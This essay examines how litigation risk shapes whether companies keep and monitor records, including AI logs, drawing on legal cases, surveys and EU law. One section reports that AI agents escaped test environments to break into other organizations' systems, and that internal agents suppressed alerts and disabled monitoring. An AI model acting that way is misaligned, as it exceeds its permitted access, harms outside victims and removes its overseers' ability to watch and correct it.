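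AI logs are more like the raw computer logs in breach cases than like breach reports. A breach report takes investigators weeks and someone has to request it, so a company can avoid having one by doing nothing. An AI system may log every prompt automatically, so to avoid having a record, someone has to turn the logging off or delete the results. The raw logs in breach cases usually remain available to the people suing, but lawyers discourage having an expert explain them in writing.

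The equivalent for AI would be a hospital's report on why its AI scribe keeps getting drug doses wrong. If hospitals followed the example of breached companies, they might keep millions of transcripts and never write that report. An outside auditor with access to the transcripts could redo the analysis, but it would be expensive. If the vendor held the transcripts and deleted them after a month, the auditor would have no report and no way to redo the analysis.

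### Bankers' private messages

American securities firms have to keep their employees' business communications, in most cases for at least three years. Many bankers discussed business in WhatsApp and text messages on their own phones, where their employers couldn't save them. In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million for failing to keep such messages, $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the futures regulator. In September 2022 the same two agencies announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against several of Wall Street's largest firms. By late 2024 the SEC alone had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on more than 100 firms.

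The bankers understood the law. The duty to keep records was decades old, the firms' own policies prohibited business messages on private apps, and some of the supervisors who were supposed to enforce those policies broke them. A clear rule was not enough to ensure that records were kept, and firms seem to have taken it seriously only once regulators began to check phones and impose large penalties.

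It is much less clear that the bankers were afraid of being sued. Some may have wanted to keep their messages out of the archive, but others were working from home during the pandemic or had clients who preferred to text. The regulators didn't need to establish the reason, because failing to keep the messages was a violation regardless. The content of the messages would be better evidence of motive. If bankers moved conversations from the firm's system to WhatsApp only when the subject became sensitive, they were probably avoiding the record. Convenience would explain more if they used WhatsApp to arrange lunch as well as to discuss trades.

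This case closely resembles shadow AI. A doctor who uses a personal chatbot account to ask about a patient is also using a quick, familiar tool that the employer can't search. But a text message has a recipient, so an investigator who suspects that a banker deleted something can look at the client's phone. The provider probably holds the only other copy of a chatbot conversation, and may delete it within weeks. Most employers also have no general duty to save AI prompts, so no regulator checks whether they did.

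### Google's deleted chats

In 2008, Google told employees to write more carefully because of the lawsuits and investigations it was facing. It also made its internal chat "off the record" by default, and for years the system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. Google later trained employees to avoid words that might interest an antitrust lawyer, such as "dominance" and "market share", and some employees routinely copied a lawyer on emails to make them look privileged.

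Google faced consequences for the practice after Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued it in 2020 over its app store. Google told almost 400 employees to preserve evidence but let each of them decide which chats to save. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had "intended to subvert the discovery process". He later told jurors that they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and in December they decided in Epic's favor.

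Two other federal judges criticized the same practice without punishing it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but he didn't impose sanctions for the chats because sanctions would not have changed his decision. He warned that Google "may not be so lucky" next time. Judge Leonie Brinkema took a similar approach in April 2025, in a case about online advertising. Google had already stopped letting chats expire for employees under a duty to preserve evidence in February 2023, while Judge Donato was considering the matter.

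Google's case is better evidence of motive than the bankers' messages, because the company itself connected the new default to litigation. It is weak evidence about uncertainty, because Google's lawyers knew that an opponent could use internal chats in court. The advice about "market share" makes sense only if someone might one day read the emails. Google couldn't, however, predict the penalty for losing the chats, which was a jury instruction in one case and a reprimand in two others.

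Of these examples, Google's chat system is technically the most similar to an AI log. The software recorded messages automatically, storing them cost almost nothing, and a single default setting determined whether they were kept for a day or for years. But Google ran its own system, while most companies that use AI depend at least partly on a vendor's settings, so a company might lose its AI logs without deciding to.

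AI logs also differ from chats in what they contain. Antitrust cases often depend on what executives intended, and people reveal their intentions when they chat with colleagues. Much of an AI log only shows what the software did. But some prompts, such as a request to describe a product defect in a way that customers won't notice, would be just as damaging as a chat. Training employees to be vague would work less well with AI, because a colleague may understand a hint that gives a chatbot too little information.

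### Cameras in the trauma room

Some hospitals film their trauma teams treating badly injured patients so that the teams can later review which steps they missed. Hospitals have done this for decades, and their teams have come to follow the standard protocol more closely, according to Williams, Pace and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a Video Recording and Review Process for Trauma Resuscitation*. The recordings can also help a patient's lawyer, so several surveys have asked hospitals why they don't make them.

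In *A multi-state survey of videotaping practices for major trauma resuscitations* (Williams et al., 1999), 34% of trauma centers that had never filmed resuscitations mentioned medicolegal concerns and 22% mentioned patient confidentiality. Centers that had stopped filming mentioned practical problems more often: 33% mentioned a lack of staff support and 24% a lack of people to run the program. About 20% of centers were filming at the time, and none of them reported medicolegal trouble.

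Hospitals then became more cautious as HIPAA, a federal health privacy law, came into force. In a survey of 125 trauma centers in the early 2000s, only 15% were filming and 40% had stopped. Most of those that had stopped cited HIPAA and scarce resources. Relias Media's *What are legal risks of videotaping trauma?* gives slightly different figures, possibly from the same survey, with 58% of responding centers filming before HIPAA and 18% afterward. The most common reasons it reports for stopping were legal concerns about privacy, consent and discoverability, and only the last of these has much to do with malpractice.

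Filming has since become more common again. *Trauma video review utilization*, a more recent national survey, found active programs at 71 of 249 centers (28.5%), and the experience of those hospitals did not support the fears about legal risk. These hospitals may not be typical, since a hospital in a state with weak legal protection might never have started filming. But *Trauma video review through the legal lens*, a review of the case law, found only two cases that explicitly mentioned such a program, and state laws protected the videos from disclosure in both. There may be few cases partly because few hospitals film and some delete the videos quickly. Even so, hospitals that have never filmed seem more afraid of lawsuits than other hospitals' experience justifies.

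The history of one Wisconsin hospital comes closest here to showing unclear law stopping a useful record. The hospital's recording program, described by Williams and colleagues, shut down after the state passed a law against voyeurism in 2001. The law made it a crime to film undressed people without their written consent and didn't specifically address filming for medical care. National bodies that accredit and pay hospitals also began to require written consent. In 2015 the hospital's lawyers and risk managers found a solution that relied on a sentence about recording in the form patients sign on admission. This allowed the hospital to film again after about 14 years without the recordings.

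The uncertainty in this case, though, was about privacy and consent, not about who would pay for a medical mistake. The solution didn't require a new law or court ruling, but it did require lawyers who were trying to find a way to make the recordings. A hospital that wanted to delete its AI transcripts might never ask its lawyers to find a way to keep them.

Trauma videos and AI scribe recordings both capture what happened to a patient, so they carry similar legal risks, but the videos take more work. At the Wisconsin hospital, someone has to press a button when the patient arrives, and senior staff have to find time to watch. The equipment cost about $9,000, and the videos stay on an offline computer in a locked closet. An AI scribe records nearly every visit in normal use, and a vendor often stores the files. The staffing problems that ended many video programs therefore wouldn't prevent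 a hospital from keeping its transcripts, but they might mean that nobody reads them.

The Wisconsin hospital discards every video after 30 days but keeps a database of the problems reviewers found and what they planned to do about them. Companies whose systems are breached often keep the raw logs but make sure nobody writes down the conclusions. An outsider who saw the hospital's database could learn what went wrong and whether anyone fixed it but, without the videos, could not tell what the reviewers had missed.

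## Can monitoring an AI system create liability that not monitoring avoids?

Suppose reviewers at the Wisconsin hospital notice that trauma teams often forget to check patients' backs for wounds. The hospital plans a fix but nobody carries it out, and a patient later dies of a back wound that the team missed. The hospital's review database would show that it had known about the danger. A hospital that never filmed its trauma teams could make the same mistake and have no such record.

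A company that doesn't monitor its AI system might still be liable for the harm it causes. When a shopper slips on spilled milk, the shop is generally liable if an employee saw the spill and left it there, or if the milk was there so long that a reasonable shop would have found it. Lawyers call the first case actual knowledge and the second constructive knowledge. If a shop never inspects its floors, its liability depends on how often a court thinks it should have. Courts have decided many cases about supermarket floors, so shops have a fair idea of how often to inspect. A company with a chatbot has no comparable way to find out how many conversations it should check.

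Knowledge can even create a duty to protect a stranger. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine that a patient is seriously dangerous, or should have determined it by the standards of their profession. Therapists can't avoid this duty by not listening, because their profession expects them to listen. Companies whose users type similar threats into a chatbot have no such settled standard.

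### How Prodigy lost by screening posts

In the 1990s, two online services were sued over what other people had written. One of them, CompuServe, carried a gossip newsletter in one of its forums, and a competitor of the newsletter sued over statements it considered defamatory. CompuServe had hired a contractor to run the forum and did not review the newsletter before it appeared. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated the company like a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book contains. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter contained.

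Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It had content rules, software that screened for offensive words, and volunteers who could delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk bulletin board accused the investment bank Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy was getting about 60,000 messages a day, too many for its staff to read. But in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge decided that Prodigy's efforts to control its boards made it a publisher, like a newspaper. Prodigy could therefore be liable for the post even if nobody there had seen it, and it would have been safer if it had never screened anything.

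Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden had proposed. The law bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

The next year, a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that Section 230 protected AOL even after it had received complaints about a post. Someone had posted fake advertisements on AOL for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran said that AOL was too slow to remove them after he complained. One of the court's reasons was that, if knowing about a post made a service liable, a service that investigated its users' posts would learn about more of them and put itself at greater risk.

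This solved Prodigy's problem, but people like Zeran could no longer sue a service that knew about a harmful post and left it up. It also didn't require services to screen posts, and a service that screened none had the same protection as one that screened them all.

The episode is weak evidence of how much fear of liability discourages monitoring. Less than nine months passed between the Prodigy ruling and Section 230, and the ruling didn't bind courts in other states, so services had little time or reason to stop screening, and lawmakers acted on a prediction that they would. Uncertainty also wasn't the main problem, because if a higher court had agreed with the ruling, the law would have been clearer and screening even riskier.

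AI developers can't count on the same protection. Section 230 covers information that comes from someone else, and a chatbot's answers come from the developer's own system. Section 230 also doesn't block every claim about what a company knew. In *Jane Doe No. 14 v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a networking site for models knew two men were using the site to find victims but didn't warn her. A federal appeals court let her claim go ahead because it didn't depend on anything the site published. The court did not decide whether the company owed her a warning.

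### New York's missing hiring audits

New York City instead requires bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received notice.

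The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which divides each race or gender group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 on its website gives rejected applicants a reason to sue.

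An employer that skips the audit can still be liable, because a hiring tool can be unlawful for its effect on a group even if the employer never measured that effect. But without an audit, rejected applicants may never learn how large the effect was or find a lawyer willing to take their case. The employer mostly fears that an audit would give applicants evidence, whereas the owner of the modeling site could argue that it had no duty to warn anyone unless it knew of the danger.

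For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (less than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the posted audits had impact ratios above 0.8. Either the audited tools were mostly fair, or employers with worse results didn't post them.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is hiding an audit from one that doesn't need one. Vague law therefore helps an employer that wants to stay silent. Fear of vague law is a separate cause of missing audits.

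The evidence that lawyers encouraged silence is second-hand. It comes from auditors, who described clients that paid for an audit and then didn't post it on their lawyers' advice. That doesn't tell us how common the advice was, but it is easy to see why a lawyer would give it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or roughly $550,000 a year. If it catches one violation in 17, the expected fine is about $32,000. Suppose that posting a bad ratio would add a 5% chance of a $2,000,000 discrimination settlement, or $100,000 on average. Silence is then $68,000 cheaper. If the city caught four violations in 17, the expected fine would be about $129,000, and the employer would do better to post the audit. (It could also stop using the tool.)

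In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble catching employers that didn't disclose their use of AI or didn't post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

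Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law firm DLA Piper now encourages employers to act before the city does. If many more audits appear while the definition of a covered tool stays as vague as it is, enforcement would explain the increase better than legal clarity would.

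### After OpenAI flagged a user

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed an educational assistant and five students at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but had not told the police.

Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI on September 2, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Global News reports 37 claims (*Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's government also sued later that month over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

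The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them. It bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. The survivors allege in their suits that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked the recommendation. OpenAI denies the survivors' claims, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

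Whoever is right, OpenAI could not have made a conscious decision about a user it had never noticed. If it had had no safety team, the plaintiffs would have to argue that it should have had one, which is harder than showing that it flagged the user and rejected a recommendation. Lawyers for breached companies worry about written recommendations for the same reason.

To see how this affects a company's choices, suppose that a chatbot's safety software flags 5,000 users each year, and that five of them will attack someone. Each attack leads to a lawsuit for $10 million.

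| What the company does | Attacks | Chance of losing each lawsuit | Expected legal cost | Cost of investigating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 5 | 10% | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Flags users but does nothing | 5 | 50% | $25 million | $0 | $25 million |
| Flags users and investigates | 1 | 20% | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |

A company that monitors its AI system but ignores what it finds pays the most. A company that acts on what it finds pays much less and prevents four attacks, but it still pays $2 million more than a company that doesn't monitor at all. If courts become stricter with companies that don't monitor, so that such a company has more than a 14% chance of losing each lawsuit, monitoring and acting on the findings becomes the cheapest choice.

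The table leaves out the other 4,995 users, who were never going to hurt anyone. Reporting them all would send the police to thousands of people who had written a violent story or said something in anger. A company afraid of another Tumbler Ridge lawsuit might do this anyway, because its lawyers would rather explain an unnecessary report than a failure to report. It might also raise the threshold for a flag so that fewer cases reach a human reviewer, or ask reviewers to make their recommendations by phone. Any of these would lower its legal risk, but the last two would make its safety work harder to check.

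Uncertainty matters more here than in the hiring case, because it is unsettled whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn people its user might harm, and how likely the harm has to be. A clear rule requiring companies to report credible threats their reviewers find would settle what OpenAI must do with a flag. But that rule alone would give companies a reason to hire fewer reviewers, so it would also need to set how much monitoring they must do.

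General warnings can become evidence too. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. An employee's memo about a product's dangers may help the company fix the product, or help a future plaintiff show that the company knew about the dangers.

### Incidents the developers disclosed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on November 16.

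The suit is almost the reverse of the Tumbler Ridge cases. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta treats inadequate monitoring as part of the wrong. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble for weeks and learned of one attack only when the victim, the AI platform Hugging Face, told it days later. A developer that read both sets of complaints could conclude that it might be sued for failing to detect a danger and for failing to act on one it detected, so it would have little reason to think that monitoring less was safe.

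Bonta also uses OpenAI's own reports against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two of them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Independent researchers would want to read both reports, but a lawyer could also use them to try to prove that OpenAI knew its safeguards were weak.

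But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that its response has included detailed technical and independent reports.

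The amount OpenAI might owe is uncertain. The state wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for a company of this size. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. With a million misled users, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits, and a judge could order the company to change how it tests its models.

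The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could begin in December or slip to January. So far, the Commission has only asked the companies for information and is assessing their replies. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the law exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, lawyers disputed whether the law covered the incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

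### Did disclosure bring the lawsuits?

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and California sued within four months. The disclosure may have led California to sue sooner, but OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face already knew. Staying silent might only have delayed the investigation and given California Attorney General Rob Bonta grounds for a worse accusation.

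The other incidents are a better test. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80, and many outsiders would probably never have learned of those with no victim to report them. Bonta now cites the total as evidence that OpenAI can't control its agents. A company with weaker monitoring might have known of only ten. If courts and the public judge developers by the number of incidents they report, those that monitor most closely will seem the most dangerous.

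Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations, and California has not sued it over the attacks. If disclosure were enough to bring a lawsuit, we might expect one against Anthropic too. But the comparison with OpenAI is rough, because the incidents differed, Bonta may have had other reasons to start with OpenAI, and the European investigations would cover both companies.

It is too early to tell whether the lawsuits have changed what developers report. California's suit was less than three weeks old at the start of December. It can't have caused the gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80, because the gap existed before the suit was filed. Lawyers' caution might have caused it, but so might slow internal reviews or disagreement about what counts as losing control.

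So far, OpenAI has kept publishing. Bonta served his subpoena on September 30, and OpenAI published the report on disabled monitoring within days and the research on supervision about a month later. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that legal exposure makes companies go quiet. But developers have other reasons to publish. The AI Act has transparency rules, customers and employees want to know about risks, and a company accused of hiding incidents has an obvious reason to look open.

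A company could also keep publishing reports while putting less in them. Researchers could compare reports from before and after November 2026 by how many incidents each one lists, how long the developer took to publish them, and whether it explains which safeguard failed. A fall in the number of incidents could reflect either legal caution or better safeguards. Legal caution would be more likely if the explanations also became vaguer while outside victims kept reporting as many attacks as before.

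### When not looking is negligent

Staying ignorant has often failed to protect defendants from liability when they could have discovered a serious danger at little cost. In 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. American courts later held asbestos manufacturers to a similar standard, requiring them to know what an expert would know and to test their own products.

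An AI developer would probably find not testing even harder to defend, because testing is already normal in its industry. As in Shavell's analysis, the company then doesn't reduce its liability by staying ignorant. The argument is weaker for a small clinic that uses an AI scribe. A jury might expect the doctor to read each note but not to compare 200 of them with recordings, so it might not blame a clinic that never ran such a comparison for missing a pattern of errors.

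A large developer can still benefit from not knowing about a danger. Punitive damages, which can greatly increase an award, usually require proof that the defendant consciously disregarded a danger, and a company that merely should have known is less likely to owe them. If the developer never ran a proper test, the plaintiff also has to prove what one would have found. That was easy in the tugboat case because the forecasts had been broadcast and other tugs had taken shelter. With an AI system, an expert could run the test years later, but only if the developer had kept the version of the model that caused the harm.

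## When is a missing record worse for the defendant than a damaging one?

Suppose an AI scribe writes down the wrong dose in March, its vendor replaces the model in May and deletes the old version, and the injured patient sues in September. The patient's expert can no longer test the model that made the mistake. Whether this helps the vendor depends on whether it could foresee a lawsuit in May, and on whether the case is in the United States or Europe.

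### Lost evidence in federal court

Rule 37(e), the American federal rule on lost electronic information, applies only if the vendor should have kept the model for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss also hurts the patient's case, the judge may do what is needed to repair the damage, such as barring the vendor from using certain evidence or letting both sides tell the jury about the deletion. The judge may order an adverse inference or a default judgment only if the vendor had what Allman (2024) calls "specific intent" to keep the evidence from the patient, and gross carelessness isn't enough.

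The committee that revised the rule in 2015 explained why in a note reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*: a party that loses something by accident may have lost evidence in its own favor. In federal court, then, a missing record is clearly worse than a damaging one only when someone destroyed it on purpose. A bad transcript might leave a hospital with a 60% chance of losing, while a default judgment makes losing certain. (A jury that merely hears about an accidental loss may still become suspicious, and in the earlier example suspicion alone made deletion the more expensive choice.)

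The rule usually doesn't cover routine deletion because the records are gone before anyone has reason to expect a lawsuit. Suppose a hospital deletes transcripts after 14 days. If a patient's husband threatens to sue on day 10, the hospital has to save the transcript. If he first threatens to sue on day 20, and nothing earlier suggested a lawsuit, the transcript is already gone and the rule doesn't apply, even if the hospital's lawyers chose 14 days to keep transcripts away from future plaintiffs.

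This makes reviewing safety incidents quickly legally inconvenient. Judges consider how much notice a party had that litigation was likely. A hospital that examines every overdose within a week will often realize by then that a lawsuit is coming, and will have to keep the transcript. If it waits for complaints instead, it may be able to let the transcript expire, although a court could decide that an obvious and serious injury was notice enough.

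Large AI developers would find it harder to argue that they couldn't foresee a lawsuit, because they face similar ones repeatedly. After dozens of claims over Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI would struggle to make that argument about another user whom its reviewers had flagged for violence.

The committee's note also explains that breaking a separate record-keeping law doesn't by itself prove that a party had to keep the record for a particular lawsuit. A police department that deleted an AI draft in violation of SB 524 could therefore still argue that it had no duty to keep the draft for the lawsuit against it. The note adds that the rule may not apply if the information was outside the party's control, which could help a hospital whose vendor deleted the transcripts. But a court might ask whether the hospital knew about the vendor's 30-day limit and did anything about it.

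The 2015 revision is also a rare example of clearer law that should have led to fewer records. It replaced the appeals courts' conflicting standards with a single one, which gave companies less reason to preserve too much. But it also made the penalty for carelessness milder in some courts, so if preservation fell after 2015, we couldn't tell how much of the fall was due to clarity. The revision also doesn't apply in state courts, which hear many malpractice suits and have their own rules on lost evidence.

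### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will soon give European courts a rule that doesn't depend on intent. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026.

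Suppose a patient in Hamburg takes an overdose because an AI scribe recorded a 15-milligram dose as 50, and she sues the vendor. She has to prove that the scribe was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the vendor has most of the evidence. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

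If the vendor doesn't hand over its logs, the court presumes that the scribe was defective. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, as an overdose probably is here. The vendor may try to rebut these presumptions, but the logs would be its best evidence. If they show that the scribe wrote 15 and the doctor changed it to 50, the vendor loses its defense by withholding them. Logs showing that the scribe made the mistake would only confirm what the court would presume without them.

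A vendor gains very little by withholding a log when only one case is at stake. But if the log shows the same error in the notes of 50 other patients, the vendor might accept losing one case for €200,000 to avoid giving those patients a reason to sue.

A court can also require the vendor to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The law firm CMS says a manufacturer may have to write a summary that helps the person suing it, which has usually been an independent expert's job. The American tactic of keeping raw logs but never explaining them in writing would be less useful against a court with this power. CMS also expects some manufacturers to respond by disclosing massive amounts of material, which could leave a patient's lawyer with millions of log entries to sort through.

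Sending AI work through a company's own lawyers may also offer less protection. In many EU countries, communications with in-house lawyers aren't privileged, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### If the vendor has no logs

A vendor that never kept logs has none at its disposal, so it hasn't obviously failed to disclose anything. A different presumption may still help the patient. The court must presume a defect or its effect if the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. That difficulty should be easier to show when the system left no record of what it did. But she still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, and the logs might have been the only source.

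The court also presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble applies this presumption to products that lack a logging function required by law. This is one of the few rules that make a manufacturer worse off because no record was made.

The vendor has other reasons to keep records for a long time. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is hard to do without old test results. The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. She normally cannot sue more than ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. A vendor that deletes its test results a year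 after release could therefore face a claim nine years later without them.

### Late laws and uncovered harms

A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, and the deadline for those laws is December 9. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In early December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft, so patients there may have to wait for a presumption that German patients can use at once.

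The national versions also differ on disclosure. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's draft would let courts decide only how a defendant presents existing evidence, and it rules out fines for refusing to disclose. Without fines, the presumption of defect would be the main reason for a Finnish company to cooperate.

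The directive mostly concerns people who make or import products, not those who use them. In Januschewsky's example, a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT doesn't become a manufacturer, and the older rules still govern her mistakes. A hospital that buys an AI scribe is in much the same position, although one that builds its own could count as a manufacturer. The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and damage to data not used for work at all. A job applicant rejected by biased software therefore can't use the directive to get the vendor's logs.

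A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims, with powers to order disclosure from companies that use high-risk AI as well as those that make it. The Commission later withdrew it, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

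### The AI Act's six months

The EU's AI Act creates a duty to keep logs for high-risk systems, whether or not anyone has been hurt. These systems include software for choosing job applicants, grading students, assessing credit and sorting emergency patients. A scribe that only drafts notes is probably not among them.

Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people spot dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't require a copy of every prompt and answer, so a log could comply and still lack the detail an auditor needs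 to reconstruct a decision.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell a system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months is long enough for a regular audit but short for a lawsuit. If a triage system sends a heart-attack patient to the back of the queue in January and her family finds a lawyer the following January, the hospital and the vendor may both have lawfully deleted the logs.

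These duties aren't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to most of the uses listed above, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The change took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

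Systems sold before the deadline can stay exempt from these rules for longer. A hiring tool that an employer bought in November 2027, for example, will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Vendors therefore have an incentive to sell before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order a company under its supervision to keep any data and documents the office needs to check compliance, and fine the company if it doesn't. This resembles Judge Wang's order to OpenAI, but it doesn't require a lawsuit. However, such an order can only preserve records that still exist when the AI Office takes an interest in the company.

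Once the Act's logging duties apply, they should strengthen claims under the Product Liability Directive. If the triage system had no logging function, the patient's family could argue that the court should presume a defect. That argument would be weaker if the system had logged everything and the hospital had deleted the logs, because the product itself would have met the requirement.

### Prompts at a brokerage

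Regulators can fine American securities firms for a missing business message no matter why it is missing, as the WhatsApp penalties showed. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

If a firm's chatbot tells a client which fund to buy, the answer is plainly a communication with a client, and so is an email that a broker drafts with AI and then sends. The firm's obligations for the broker's prompts and unsent drafts are less clear. The rules are older than chatbots, and a firm could argue that typing into software isn't communicating with anyone. Judge Patti's remark that chatbots are tools, not persons, helped Sohyon Warner keep her chats private, and a brokerage might use the same idea to avoid saving its brokers' chats.

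A cautious firm would probably save the prompts, since storage is cheap and fines for missing messages have been very large. Legal uncertainty would then lead to more records, because the firm would be unsure what penalty it faced for not having them. The firm might also ban the chatbot, in which case some brokers would presumably use chatbots on their own phones.

### Records that help the defendant

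Organizations also have their own reasons to keep logs. *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, a guide for hospital lawyers from the law firm Foley, argues that liability will often depend on whether the hospital defined the tool's purpose and required meaningful human review. If someone challenges a note or a bill, the hospital will have to show that it supervised the system reasonably. Foley therefore advises hospitals to document their oversight and every step of introducing the software, including how they tested it with different accents and background noise.

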